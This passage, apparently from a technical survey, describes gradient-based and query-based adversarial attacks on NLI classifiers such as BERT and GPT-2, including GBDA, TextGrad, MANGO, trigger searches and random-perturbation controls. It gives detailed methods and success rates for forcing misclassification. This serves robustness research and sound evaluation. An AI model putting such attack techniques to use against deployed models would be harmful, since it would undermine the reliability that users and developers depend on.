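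At every step, GBDA adds random noise before the softmax, a method known as Gumbel-softmax:

$$\tilde\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_{ij} + \gamma_{ij})/T\right)}{\sum_{v}\exp\left((\Theta_{iv} + \gamma_{iv})/T\right)}$$

Each $\gamma_{ij}$ is a draw from the Gumbel distribution, so the word with the highest noisy value is a random draw from exactly the probabilities that $\Theta$ defines. The temperature $T$ determines how much of the weight this word receives. If two words have noisy values of 2 and 1, their weights are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, but 95% and 5% at a temperature of one third.

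In the couch example, a 95–5 mixture has a loss of only 0.45, so the attack gains much less from blending the two words. A temperature close to zero would remove almost all the blending, but most draws would then have a gradient near zero, which would give the search little guidance.

GBDA minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_{\text{margin}}(\tilde\pi)\right] + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\bigl(1 - R_{\text{BERT}}(x,\tilde\pi)\bigr)$$

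The first is the margin loss, which replaces cross-entropy:

$$\ell_{\text{margin}} = \max\Bigl(s_y - \max_{k \neq y} s_k + \kappa,\; 0\Bigr)$$

The margin loss reaches zero once the score of some wrong label exceeds that of the gold label $y$ by $\kappa$. Guo and colleagues tried values of 3, 5 and 10. A margin of 5 makes the wrong label about 148 times as probable as the gold label. Because the loss uses the scores before the softmax, its gradient does not shrink when the model gives the gold label a probability near 1. Once the loss is zero, the remaining steps can improve the wording.

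The second term is the negative log-likelihood of the text under a language model that predicts each token from the ones before it. This model must share the target's vocabulary, so Guo and colleagues trained their own for BERT. The third term uses BERTScore, which compares context-dependent vectors to find the token in the edited sentence most similar to each original token. It then averages the similarities, giving rare tokens more weight. The weight $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ lies between 20 and 200, and $\lambda_{\text{lm}}$ is 1.

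GBDA takes 100 optimisation steps, with ten noisy draws at each step. It then draws up to 100 real sentences from the final probabilities and stops at the first one that fools the model. Before counting a success, Guo and colleagues convert each sentence to text and tokenise it again, which changes about 2% of the tokens.

On MultiNLI, GBDA lowers BERT's accuracy from 84.6% to 7.1% when it edits one sentence of the pair and to 10.2% when it edits the other. The lower figure is most likely for edits to the hypothesis, because the same paper lists BERT-Attack's hypothesis results first. GPT-2's accuracy falls from 81.7% to 2.8% and 11.0%, respectively.

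The final probabilities can also be used to attack other models. Guo and colleagues optimised them on GPT-2, then tested up to 1,000 draws per pair on BERT, using only the labels it returned. BERT's accuracy fell to 2.3% and 10.8%, after an average of 37 and 133 queries respectively. The 2.3% is lower than in the white-box attack, but this test allowed ten times as many draws, and the edited sentences were less similar to the originals.

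None of the three terms measures whether the edit preserves the true label. In one MultiNLI pair, the premise says that pesticide concentrations should not exceed certain official values, and the hypothesis says that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum. GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", and the model's answer changed from "contradiction" to "entailment". The new hypothesis no longer contradicts the premise, so the pair is not adversarial. A large margin probably makes such cases more common, because a good model is most likely to be confident of another label when that label is correct.

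### TextGrad

*TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) deals with the gap by running the model only on real sentences. The attack has one variable $z_i$ for the probability of editing position $i$ and variables $u_{ij}$ for the probability of choosing candidate $j$ there. The $z_i$ must sum to at most the permitted number of edits. A masked language model proposes 50 candidates per position, and the attack discards word fragments, stop words and antonyms listed in WordNet. An eight-token hypothesis needs 408 variables, compared with 240,000 for GBDA.

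Each step has three parts:

1. Draw at random which positions to edit and which candidates to use. Do this 20 times, which gives 20 real sentences.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards on each sentence and average the gradients with respect to $z$ and $u$.
3. Move $z$ and $u$ a short way against the average gradient, then shift them to the nearest values that respect the limits.

Leaving aside a term for fluency, the derivative with respect to $z_i$ on one of these sentences is

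$$(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{original}})^\top g_i$$

This is HotFlip's swap score, with the gradient taken at the sentence just drawn. TextGrad therefore averages such scores over hundreds of edited sentences, whereas HotFlip computes its first score from the original sentence alone. In the couch example, TextGrad would always measure a loss of 0.2. The gradient would still point misleadingly from "couch" to "settee" and from "settee" back to "couch", but TextGrad could not count a mixture of the two words as a success.

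After 20 steps, TextGrad draws 20 more sentences and keeps the successful one that is most probable under GPT-2. If none succeeds, it restarts from other values, up to ten times. The average number of restarts was between 1.6 and 1.8.

Hou and colleagues compared attacks on MultiNLI hypotheses. Except for GBDA, which has no fixed limit, each attack could change up to a quarter of the words, or two words in an eight-word hypothesis. These are the success rates:

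| Attack | Uses gradients | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | yes | 54.4% | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| BERT-Attack | no | 88.8% | 86.8% | 85.2% |
| greedy search | no | 88.2% | 90.4% | 88.7% |
| GBDA | yes | 93.4% | – | – |
| TextGrad | yes | 94.1% | 95.4% | 94.4% |

The GBDA code came with a language model for BERT's vocabulary only, which is why two of its cells are empty.

HotFlip, TextGrad and the greedy search all chose from candidates produced in the same way. The greedy search, which runs the model on each candidate, beat HotFlip by 34 points on BERT and 64 on RoBERTa. Most of HotFlip's deficit therefore seems to come from relying on the first-order estimate, and testing a shortlist of candidates on the model should recover much of it. Comparing TextGrad with greedy search is a fairer measure of what the relaxation adds, and TextGrad leads by 5 to 6 points. Part of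 that lead comes from restarts. Without them, TextGrad's success rate on BERT falls to 91.9%, and also removing the random sampling of real sentences lowers it to 85.4%, below greedy search.

HotFlip's poor result on RoBERTa does not hold for every inference corpus. On the much smaller RTE corpus, its success rate was 70.3% against RoBERTa, compared with 45.5% against BERT.

Hou and colleagues also had four people label 100 of TextGrad's successful edits, but only on film-review sentences from SST-2. On average, the annotators chose the original label for 43.5% of them, which is below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. The rate for BAE, the most fluent of the rival attacks, was 39.8%. Edits change the true label of SNLI pairs more easily than that of film reviews, so a 94% success rate on an inference corpus does not measure how often the model is wrong.

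### MANGO

Gaiński and Bałazy's attack, MANGO, optimises mixtures but converts them to words one position at a time. It uses GBDA's three loss terms without the Gumbel noise. After 100 optimisation steps, it picks the position with the highest entropy, where the conversion is likely to do the most damage. It tests up to five tokens there by running the model, fixes the best one, and optimises the remaining positions again to compensate. Each round has half as many steps as the last, and the attack ends when every position holds a real token.

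MANGO converts the most mixed position first, while many other positions can still adjust, even though a nearly settled one would be easier to convert. In the couch example, it would find that both words leave the loss at 0.2, choose one of them, and look for an error elsewhere in the sentence.

MANGO picks the five tokens by averaging each candidate's current probability with the cosine similarity between the change needed to reach that token and the direction in which the loss falls fastest. On a small sample of film reviews, the average worked better than either measure alone.

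Gaiński and Bałazy attacked a BERT model on 1,000 MultiNLI pairs from the model's training set, where its accuracy was 94.7%. Their results are therefore not comparable with those of Guo and colleagues, who used test pairs.

| Attack | Accuracy, premise edited | Accuracy, hypothesis edited | Queries per hypothesis | Similarity, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| naive relaxation | 31.6% | 8.4% | 97 | 0.89 |
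| GBDA | 5.9% | 0.6% | 1,044 | 0.81 |
| MANGO | 2.4% | 0.3% | 258 | 0.89 |
| BERT-Attack | 3.9% | 2.6% | 95 | 1.00 |

Both attacks minimise the same loss, so MANGO's improvement over the naive version comes from converting one position at a time. The improvement is large for premises and small for hypotheses, where the naive attack already does well. MANGO also uses about a quarter as many queries as GBDA. It beats BERT-Attack by at most 2.3 points, and each of its optimisation steps includes a backward pass that BERT-Attack does not need.

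Gaiński and Bałazy drew two MultiNLI examples at random from those whose altered hypotheses scored above 0.9 for similarity to the originals. In one, the premise describes houses filled with embroidery, and the original hypothesis denies that there is any. MANGO changed the hypothesis to "there is no erosion in the ruins", and GBDA changed it to describe the embroidery as "liturgical". The model predicted "neutral" both times. Both predictions are correct, because the premise mentions neither erosion nor the purpose of the embroidery.

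### Moving the embeddings directly, and the evidence on SNLI

An attacker can also shift the embeddings directly, without using word probabilities. In *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2022) add a penalty on the total length of the shifts, which keeps most positions near their original word. After each gradient step, they replace every shifted vector with the token embedding closest to it in direction. If this gives a sentence the attack has already tried, they continue from the shifted vectors, so that small steps can add up to a new word.

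On MultiNLI, this lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 81.7% to 3.0% with edited premises and to 1.3% with edited hypotheses. Sadrizadeh and colleagues conclude that the attack is about as strong as GBDA, because they read GBDA's results as 2.8% for premises and 11.0% for hypotheses. But GBDA's results probably list the hypothesis first, in which case the newer attack lowers accuracy further whichever sentence is edited.

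The papers on GBDA, TextGrad, MANGO and this attack report no SNLI results. For SNLI there is the trigger search by Song and colleagues, which uses a relaxation to find one phrase for many pairs, and a projected-gradient version of BERT-Attack. Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, report these figures for a BERT with 89.4% accuracy before the attack:

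| Edited side | Accuracy, original BERT-Attack | Accuracy, projected-gradient version | Words changed | Queries | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hypothesis | 7.4% | 3.2% | 8.2% | 12 | 0.75 |
| premise | 16.1% | 12.6% | 6.3% | 18 | 0.82 |

The new version, shown in the last three columns, appears better than the original on every measure, but there are good reasons for caution. Waghela and colleagues say the original BERT-Attack optimises using gradients, although it uses none. Their own method projects the edited text onto a space defined by an image-recognition network such as ResNet, and they do not explain how that would yield words.

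The reported share of words changed, 8.2%, is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy of 3.2%. To lower accuracy that far, the attack must change at least one word in nearly every hypothesis the model originally got right, and one word is about 12% of an average hypothesis of about eight words. Until someone reproduces these results, they are weak evidence that gradients improve on BERT-Attack.

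### When the extra cost is worth paying

Guo and colleagues report that GBDA takes about 20 seconds per example, which they consider on par with BERT-Attack. But Hou and colleagues measured a large difference in speed between the two on SST-2 sentences. The last two columns show how long each attack would need for SNLI at the same speed.

| Attack | Seconds per sentence | SNLI test set | SNLI training set |
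|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1.03 | 3 hours | 7 days |
| BERT-Attack | 1.69 | 5 hours | 11 days |
| TextGrad | 3.65 | 10 hours | 23 days |
| GBDA | 11.44 | 31 hours | 73 days |

No running time is reported for HotFlip, but the number of passes through the model allows a rough comparison. Two greedy swaps with HotFlip need two gradients and a few forward passes to check the result. TextGrad computes 400 gradients before any restart, and GBDA computes 1,000.

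An eight-word hypothesis with 50 candidates per position has 400 possible single-word edits. Running the model on all of them takes as many forward passes as one start of TextGrad, needs no backward passes and is certain to find the best edit. Changing two words gives 70,000 combinations, so a joint search begins to make sense. It also makes sense when any word in the vocabulary can be a substitute.

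The most efficient way to use a relaxation is to run it only on the pairs that simpler attacks fail to break. A greedy search that succeeds on 88% of pairs leaves 12%, and TextGrad could attack that share of the SNLI test set in a little over an hour at its average speed. It would take longer in practice, because difficult pairs need more restarts. This second pass matters most when someone wants to claim that a model is robust.

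*RL-ATTACK* (2026), whose attacker is trained by reinforcement learning and uses no gradients of the target, lowers the accuracy of an ordinary BERT trained on SNLI to 2.0% with about 13 queries per pair, so an attack that takes more computation can lower it little further. A relaxation is more useful for choosing which edits to make, because the attacker can add any differentiable requirement to the loss, such as Minervini and Riedel's inconsistency loss. The attacker can also sample hundreds of edited versions of the same pair from GBDA's final probabilities with little extra computation. A tester who has people relabel several of them is more likely to find one that keeps its true label.

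## Testing against random perturbation

A gradient attack that lowers an SNLI model's accuracy from 90% to 10% shows that the model is fragile, but randomly chosen words might have done as much damage. Repeating the attack with random choices instead of gradient-based ones tests whether the gradient helped. Papers use "random" to describe at least four such controls, which test different things.

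| Control | What the tester does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| one random word | adds a word drawn by chance and keeps it, whatever its effect | the damage that any added word would do |
| best of many random words (random search) | draws many words, runs the model on each and keeps the most damaging | the damage that trial and error can do |
| random noise | adds a random vector to the embeddings | whether the direction of a shift matters, or only its size |
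| random typos or word order | misspells a word or shuffles the sentence | how the model handles damaged text |

### Random noise

Suppose an attacker moves a word's embedding a short distance $r$ in the direction of a unit vector $u$. To first order, the loss changes by $r\,u^\top g = r\,\lVert g\rVert \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and the gradient $g$. A step along the gradient has a cosine of 1. For a random direction, turn the axes so that the gradient lies along the first one, and the cosine becomes the first of $u$'s $d$ coordinates. The squares of these coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, which must be $1/d$. In many dimensions each coordinate is also close to normal, so

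$$\mathbb{E}[\cos\theta] = 0, \qquad \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta]} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|\cos\theta| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

For a 300-dimensional GloVe vector, the last expression is 0.046, so a random step changes the loss on average by 4.6% as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. Half of all random steps lower the loss. The value is 0.071 for the 128-dimensional embeddings of the small ELECTRA and 0.029 for the 768-dimensional embeddings of BERT-base. This assumes that the step is short enough for the first-order estimate to hold and that every direction is equally likely.

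The same geometry determines how much noise it takes to change a prediction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) that, to change a linear classifier's label in $d$ dimensions, random noise must be roughly $\sqrt d$ times as long as the shortest vector that changes it, or about 17 times as long in 300 dimensions. An earlier paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), gives a factor of at least 15 for a linear classifier in 2,500 dimensions.

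The gap narrows quickly if the attacker can search for the worst vector within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. The factor then falls to about $\sqrt{d/m}$, which is 10 when $m$ is 1% of $d$.

Fawzi and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear classifiers, provided that the boundary between two labels is nearly flat. For random noise in 300 dimensions, their condition requires the boundary to curve no more than a sphere whose radius is 1,500 times the distance from the input to the boundary. An SNLI model's boundary may well curve more than that.

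Noise experiments on BERT nevertheless show the expected gap. Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, added one vector to the embedding of every token in every input. They either drew the vector at random or trained it with gradients to raise the average loss, and limited its length to at most 0.2, well below that of a typical token embedding. One of their tasks was QNLI, a two-label inference task made from questions and Wikipedia sentences:

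| Vector added to every token | Accuracy at length 0.1 | Accuracy at length 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| random | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| trained with gradients | 89.7% | 49.9% |

At length 0.2, the trained vector reduces BERT's accuracy to chance, while a random vector of the same length lowers it by 0.3 points. The two vectors disturb the embeddings about equally, with tokens keeping 89% of their five nearest neighbours after the random shift and 88% after the trained one. The vector's direction therefore matters a great deal, at least for shifts that can't be produced by typing different text.

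### The best of many draws

Words are discrete, unlike continuous inputs such as pixels, so a gradient attack cannot change them by stepping along the gradient. It has to choose from the same vocabulary as random search, and comparing the two methods means comparing how effective a word each can find.

Let $X_1, \dots, X_N$ be the changes in loss caused by $N$ candidate words. Suppose that each is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$. A single draw then gains nothing on average. The best of $N$ draws satisfies

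$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_i X_i\Bigr] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$$

The proof, as given in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025), takes three steps. For any $\delta > 0$, Jensen's inequality gives $\exp(\delta\,\mathbb{E}[\max X_i]) \le \mathbb{E}[\exp(\delta \max X_i)]$. The largest of $N$ positive numbers is no greater than their sum, and each term $\mathbb{E}[\exp(\delta X_i)]$ is at most $\exp(\sigma^2\delta^2/2)$ for a normal variable. Taking logarithms leads to

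$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_i X_i\Bigr] \le \frac{\log N}{\delta} + \frac{\sigma^2\delta}{2}$$

and the right-hand side is smallest at $\delta = \sqrt{2\log N}/\sigma$, which yields the bound.

The draws need not be independent. *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys* (2008) points out that the bound holds whatever the dependence among them, which is useful here because words with similar embeddings have similar effects. For independent draws, *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) has a sharper approximation, which shows how far the average lies below the bound. In units of $\sigma$:

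| Words tried | Upper bound | Approximate average, independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 256 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 30,000 | 4.5 | 4.1 |

Trying 100 words achieves more than 60% of the gain from trying all 30,000, because the maximum grows only with the square root of the logarithm of $N$, the number of words tried.

This changes the meaning of the 0.046. If differences between word embeddings pointed in random directions, their cosines with the gradient would have a standard deviation of 0.058 in 300 dimensions. The highest cosine would average at most about 0.26 among 30,000 words and at most about 0.18 among 100. A gradient-chosen word would therefore beat the best of 100 random words by a factor of about 1.5, whereas a trained noise vector can follow the gradient exactly and beat random noise by a factor of 20 or more.

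Even that factor assumes the gradient ranks the words perfectly. If the HotFlip score has a correlation of $\rho$ with the true change in loss, and the two are jointly normal, the highest-scoring word gains about $4.1\rho$ standard deviations on average. This is less than the best of 100 tested words gains if $\rho$ is below about 0.6.

SNLI models violate these assumptions in two ways. First, the average effect of a word is not zero. A well-trained model has a low loss on most pairs, so the loss can rise more than it can fall, and an added word may also make the original label wrong. Second, the effects are not normally distributed, because a few words, such as "nobody", raise the loss far more than would be likely under a normal distribution.

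If a share $q$ of the vocabulary works as a trigger, $N$ random draws find at least one trigger with probability $1 - (1-q)^N$. This formula does not assume a normal distribution. With $q$ at 1%, the probability is 63% for 100 draws and 92% for 256. If only one word in 30,000 works, 256 draws find it less than 1% of the time, so using the gradient to guide the search is worthwhile.

### One random word

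In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, Verma and Agarwal ran the clearest test of a single random word on SNLI, as a control for the triggers they carried over from ESIM to ELECTRA. They drew words at random from SNLI's vocabulary, spread evenly over the three labels, and put them in front of the hypothesis, as they did with the triggers. Each test set had about 1,000 validation pairs per label.

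| Gold label | No added word | Random word | Gradient-found word |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | 90.23% | 71.20% | 25.78% |
| neutral | 86.70% | 83.98% | 25.76% |
| contradiction | 91.06% | 91.57% | 83.63% |

On entailment pairs, a random word lowers ELECTRA's accuracy by 19 points, about 30% of the 64-point drop from gradient-found words. Without this control, the whole 64-point drop would seem to be due to the attack. On neutral pairs, a random word lowers accuracy by less than 3 points, not much more than the comparison's sampling error of about 1.6 points. On contradiction pairs, the half-point difference is well within the error.

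Compared with random words, gradient-chosen words have the largest effect on neutral pairs, where they lower accuracy by 58 points more. The difference is 45 points for entailment and 8 for contradiction. Judged only by the raw drop in accuracy, entailment looks slightly more vulnerable than neutral.

The pattern in the random column follows from what the labels mean. A random noun such as "diners" or "road" can turn an entailment pair into a neutral one, but it is less likely to change the correct label of a neutral or contradiction pair. Of the 19 points lost on entailment, 14 went to "neutral" answers and 5 to "contradiction", so part of the loss is probably not error.

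Verma and Agarwal also counted how often each word occurs with each label in SNLI. A word unrelated to the labels would occur with its most frequent label about a third of the time. The share was 38% to 62% for the random words in their examples and 79% to 100% for the gradient-found words, including 96% for "nobody".

The comparison slightly favours the random words, which have nothing to lose in the transfer from ESIM to ELECTRA.

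### The best of many random words

A second study appears to find that gradients hardly matter. The SNLI experiments in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, by Arockiaraj and colleagues, include a "random" attack next to the HotFlip-style search. The attack samples words from the vocabulary and then selects among them by the model's loss with the word in place, so it is random search. These are the accuracies that remain:

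| Gold label → wanted label | Random search | Accuracy | Gradient search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment → contradiction | sisters | 0.60% | mars | 0.12% |
| entailment → neutral | zombie | 0.18% | joyously | 0.003% |
| neutral → contradiction | no | 3.5% | cats | 2.6% |
| neutral → entailment | rats | 10.4% | mars | 1.4% |
| contradiction → neutral | festival | 66.1% | joyously | 59.5% |
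| contradiction → entailment | talents | 66.7% | amusing | 66.1% |

In five of the six rows, random search lowers accuracy by about 90% or more of the amount the gradient does. The exception is the change from contradiction to neutral, where the fall is two thirds as large. On entailment pairs, the difference between 0.60% and 0.12% does not matter in practice, since both words cause the model to misclassify almost every pair. On neutral pairs with "entailment" as the target, random search leaves seven times as many correct answers as the gradient.

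Arockiaraj and colleagues also tested words they chose themselves, keeping the better of one or two candidates. Even with almost no search, "except" lowered accuracy on entailment pairs to 5.1%. But "because", chosen to turn neutral pairs into entailments, raised accuracy on them from 88.1% to 95.7%.

The two studies do not conflict, because one measured the average effect of a random word and the other measured the effect of the most damaging word in a sample. Suppose that 2% of all words reduce accuracy on entailment pairs to zero and that the other 98% leave it at 72.7%. The average accuracy over random words is then 71.2%, which is what Verma and Agarwal found. A sample of 100 random words, however, has an 87% chance of including at least one of the damaging words. This hypothetical example shows that a vocabulary can contain very damaging words even when the average word does little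 harm.

The models also differ. Arockiaraj and colleagues selected words using the model they attacked, whereas Verma and Agarwal selected words using ESIM and applied them to ELECTRA. Some of the difference in results may come from this rather than from the selection method.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* does not report how many words its random search on SNLI drew, so we cannot tell from its results how many random draws it takes to match the gradient-based search. A random search that finds "no" has probably drawn many words.

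Song and colleagues did fix the number. They drew 256 random word sequences, ran ESIM with each and kept the one that left the lowest accuracy. They did the same with 256 phrases from their text generator, which gives a control for their natural triggers. On entailment pairs, every method left at most 0.36%. The other labels separate the methods:

| Gold label | Trigger length | Best of 256 random sequences | Gradient search | Best of 256 generated phrases | Natural trigger (gradient) |
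|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | 3 words | 17.43% | 0.06% | 11.59% | 2.52% |
| neutral | 5 words | 3.45% | 0.00% | 13.36% | 2.27% |
| neutral | 8 words | 7.80% | 0.00% | 8.01% | 3.26% |
| contradiction | 3 words | 61.48% | 47.20% | 58.02% | 54.56% |
| contradiction | 5 words | 53.35% | 13.44% | 55.51% | 40.07% |
| contradiction | 8 words | 50.82% | 23.02% | 42.79% | 26.78% |

Gradient search outperforms random search most where effective triggers are rare. The gap is largest, at 40 points, for five-word triggers on contradiction pairs. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has more than $10^{22}$ five-word sequences, and random search draws only 256 of them, while gradient search can improve a trigger one word at a time. Film reviews are also harder to attack with random triggers than entailment pairs are. With three-word triggers, random search reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 49%, and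 gradient search reduced it to 19%.

The comparison with random phrases favors the gradient search. Song and colleagues gave each method 256 final candidates, but each natural trigger came from 1,000 gradient steps and each random phrase took a single evaluation. Random search with a comparable number of model runs would have done better, though the best result improves slowly as more phrases are tried, which suggests that it would not have closed a 40-point gap. For single-word triggers on entailment pairs, there is hardly any gap. Wallace and colleagues caused misclassifications on those pairs without any search on the model, using words typical of contradiction hypotheses, such as "tv".

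### Random typos

A misspelled word usually leaves the meaning intact, so a typo is a more reliable test than an added word. If a model changes its answer because "the" is misspelled as "teh", it has almost certainly made an error.

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, put one random typo into each hypothesis of MultiNLI's development set. They either swapped two neighbouring letters or replaced a letter with the one next to it on the keyboard. These are the accuracies on the part of the set that comes from the same kinds of text as the training data:

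| Model | Before | With one typo |
|---|---|---|
| stacked LSTMs on word vectors | 74.2% | 51.1% |
| stacked LSTMs with added character-level vectors | 73.7% | 68.3% |
| one LSTM layer, average over positions, attention | 71.3% | 66.6% |
| one LSTM layer, maximum over positions (InferSent) | 70.3% | 58.3% |
| simple LSTM, average over positions | 70.2% | 65.0% |
| sum of word vectors | 63.5% | 60.3% |

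The model that performs best on the original text performs worst once typos are added. Naik and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how each handles unfamiliar words. A model that looks up whole words treats most misspellings as unknown, so a single typo in effect deletes a word. Character-level vectors preserve some information about the original word. Summing or averaging over all positions dilutes one bad vector, whereas taking the maximum can pass on an odd value unchanged.

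They also compared types of typo on the four more elaborate models. For three of them, accuracy varied by less than three points across letter swaps, keyboard slips, typos in content words and typos in function words. For the stacked LSTMs on word vectors, it ranged from 43.0% with letter swaps to 51.1% with typos in content words. Typos in words like "the" do as much damage as typos in nouns, which suggests that the unknown vector itself disturbs the model, beyond any loss of information.

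None of these models is a transformer. Misspellings should affect BERT less, since it can split them into familiar word pieces. The experiment also does not include a gradient attack for comparison. On news texts, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared their gradient attack, HotFlip, with an attacker that queried the classifier with random character changes and kept the most effective ones. HotFlip was much more damaging, as one would expect when a text has many positions to change and several changes have to work together.

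### Shuffled word order

Shuffling the words reveals a different fault than an ordinary attack does. An ordinary attack looks for pairs where the correct label stays the same but the prediction changes. A thorough shuffle destroys the meaning, so it tests whether the model still makes the same prediction without it.

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, trained models on MultiNLI and tested them on several corpora, including SNLI. They shuffled the words of the premise and of the hypothesis so that no word kept its position, and made 100 versions of each pair. They left out pairs with sentences too short for this. The results on SNLI's test set are:

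| Model | Accuracy, original order | Shuffles given the gold label, originally correct pairs | Pairs with at least one of 100 shuffles given the gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 88.3% | 76.0% | 98.8% |
| DistilBERT | 73.8% | 77.0% | 95.0% |
| InferSent | 56.0% | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| LSTM | 55.2% | 77.1% | 86.2% |
| convolutional network | 50.1% | 80.9% | 82.1% |

The most striking number, in the last column, is also the least informative because it is the best of 100 draws. A program that guessed among the three labels would hit the gold label at least once for practically every pair. A model that ignored word order would score only its original accuracy, so high values do not show that a model ignores word order.

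The middle column is better evidence. When RoBERTa labels a pair correctly, it also gives the gold label to 76% of the shuffled versions, compared with 33% for guessing. It does so with high confidence, rather than choosing between near-equal probabilities. Remnants of the original word order explain only part of this, since the transformers still gave the gold label to 66% of the shuffles that preserved the fewest pairs of neighbouring words.

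Sinha and colleagues asked two experts in inference, one of them a linguist, to label 200 shuffled MultiNLI pairs. The experts agreed with the gold label on 58% and 38% of the pairs. All the shuffles were ones that RoBERTa had given the gold label, so the experts can't be compared fairly with the model. Still, the results show that people can recover the label from jumbled words only some of the time.

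Shuffled text has no clear correct label, so the 76% figure does not measure accuracy. It is not a sign of robustness either, because a model can keep its answer on most shuffles and still change it when an attacker replaces one word. For example, the basic decomposable attention model ignores word order by design, so it keeps its answer on every shuffle, but adding one word can change that answer.

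Sinha and colleagues largely removed the fault by training RoBERTa to make its predictions as uncertain as possible on shuffled pairs. On SNLI's test set, the share of pairs with at least one accepted shuffle fell from 98.3% to 32.9%, and accuracy on unshuffled pairs did not fall. A model that gave all shuffled text the same label would score a third.

### A fair control

The two most important controls for a gradient attack on SNLI are random search and the average effect of a random word. Both should match the attack in everything except the use of the gradient.

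1. **Use the same positions and operation.** If the attack puts a word in front of the hypothesis, the control does too. If the attack can choose which word to replace, the control draws the position as well as the new word.
2. **Allow the same number of edits**, counted in words. A three-word trigger needs a three-word control, since longer triggers do more damage even when chance picks them.
3. **Apply the filters before drawing.** If the similarity filter allows 50 replacements for a word, draw from those 50. Drawing from the whole vocabulary and discarding failures would use up hundreds of draws for each valid one.
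4. **Give both the same number of model runs.** One update of the one-word trigger search takes a forward pass, a backward pass and 40 test runs. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, ten updates cost 430 runs, so random search may test 430 words on batches of the same size. When the filters leave only 400 possible swaps, 400 runs let either method find the best one, so the comparison has to use a smaller budget.
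5. **Select on one set of pairs and measure on another.** The best of 430 words on the development pairs is partly the luckiest, and its effect on the test pairs will usually be smaller.
6. **Report the average and the best separately, for each gold label.** A tester who has run the model on 1,000 random words can work out both the average damage and the expected best of any smaller number of draws. Repeating the whole random search several times shows how much its result depends on luck.
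7. **Have people relabel samples from both arms without telling them which is which.** The gradient search may favour words that change the true label more often than random words do, which would inflate its lead.

Random search doesn't use the results of earlier draws to choose later ones, so an attack that outperforms it may still do worse than a guided search that only queries the model.

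## Testing against searches that only query the model

A guided search keeps the edits that lowered the gold label's probability and builds on them. It needs the model's output probabilities but no gradient, and it is a harder baseline for a gradient attack to beat than random search is. Yoo and colleagues point out that papers introducing a new search often change the allowed edits as well, so a higher success rate may only reflect looser limits on the edits. As with random search, a fair comparison gives both methods the same allowed edits and counts how many times each runs the model.

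### A sampler with and without the gradient

Zhang and colleagues, whose attack produced the "device near his home" example, tested a version with gradients and a version without. Both use Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a general method for drawing samples from a distribution known only up to a constant factor. For a sentence $x$ and a wrong label $t$, the target distribution is

$$\pi(x) \propto P_{\text{LM}}(x)\; p_\theta(t \mid x)$$

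The first factor is the sentence's probability under a language model, and the second is the probability that the attacked model gives to the wrong label. A sentence scores well if it is fluent and misleading. Neither factor measures whether the edit preserves the meaning.

The version without gradients works as follows:

1. Go to the next word of the sentence, starting again at the beginning after the last word.
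2. Choose at random whether to replace the word, delete it or insert a new one.
3. For a replacement, shortlist 30 words that fit the context. One language model predicts the word from the text before it and another from the text after it, and the score is the product of the two probabilities. An insertion puts in a random word and then replaces it in the same way.
4. Run the attacked model on the 30 candidate sentences and draw one with a probability proportional to $\pi$.
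5. Accept or reject the new sentence by the rule below. After a rejection, the old sentence stays.
6. Stop when the model's answer changes, or after 200 proposals.

If $g(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$, the sampler accepts with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\pi(x')\,g(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\,g(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

Suppose proposals in both directions are equally likely, and the new sentence is a fifth as probable under the language model. If the new sentence raises the wrong label's probability from 2% to 30%, the ratio is $0.2 \times 15 = 3$ and the sampler accepts. If it raises the probability only to 4%, the ratio is 0.4, and the sampler accepts 40% of the time. The sampler can therefore accept a worse sentence and later reach a better one from it.

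A replacement and its reverse are usually not equally likely, because step 4 already favours sentences with a high $\pi$. If the old and new words are on the same shortlist, $g(x' \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi(x')$ and $g(x \mid x')$ to $\pi(x)$, so the terms cancel and $\alpha$ is 1. The sampler rejects a replacement only when the shortlist for the reverse replacement is different or lacks the old word.

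The white-box version multiplies the shortlist score in step 3 by

$$\cos\left(\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial e_a},\; e_a - e_b\right)$$

where $L_t$ is the loss on the wrong label, $a$ the current word and $b$ its replacement. The cosine is positive when the gradient predicts that the swap will lower this loss. Unlike the HotFlip score, it ignores how far apart the two words are. In the earlier worked example, HotFlip ranked the distant word "sleeping" first as a replacement for "performing". The cosine would put "entertaining" first with 0.98, and "playing" and "sleeping" would tie at 0.95.

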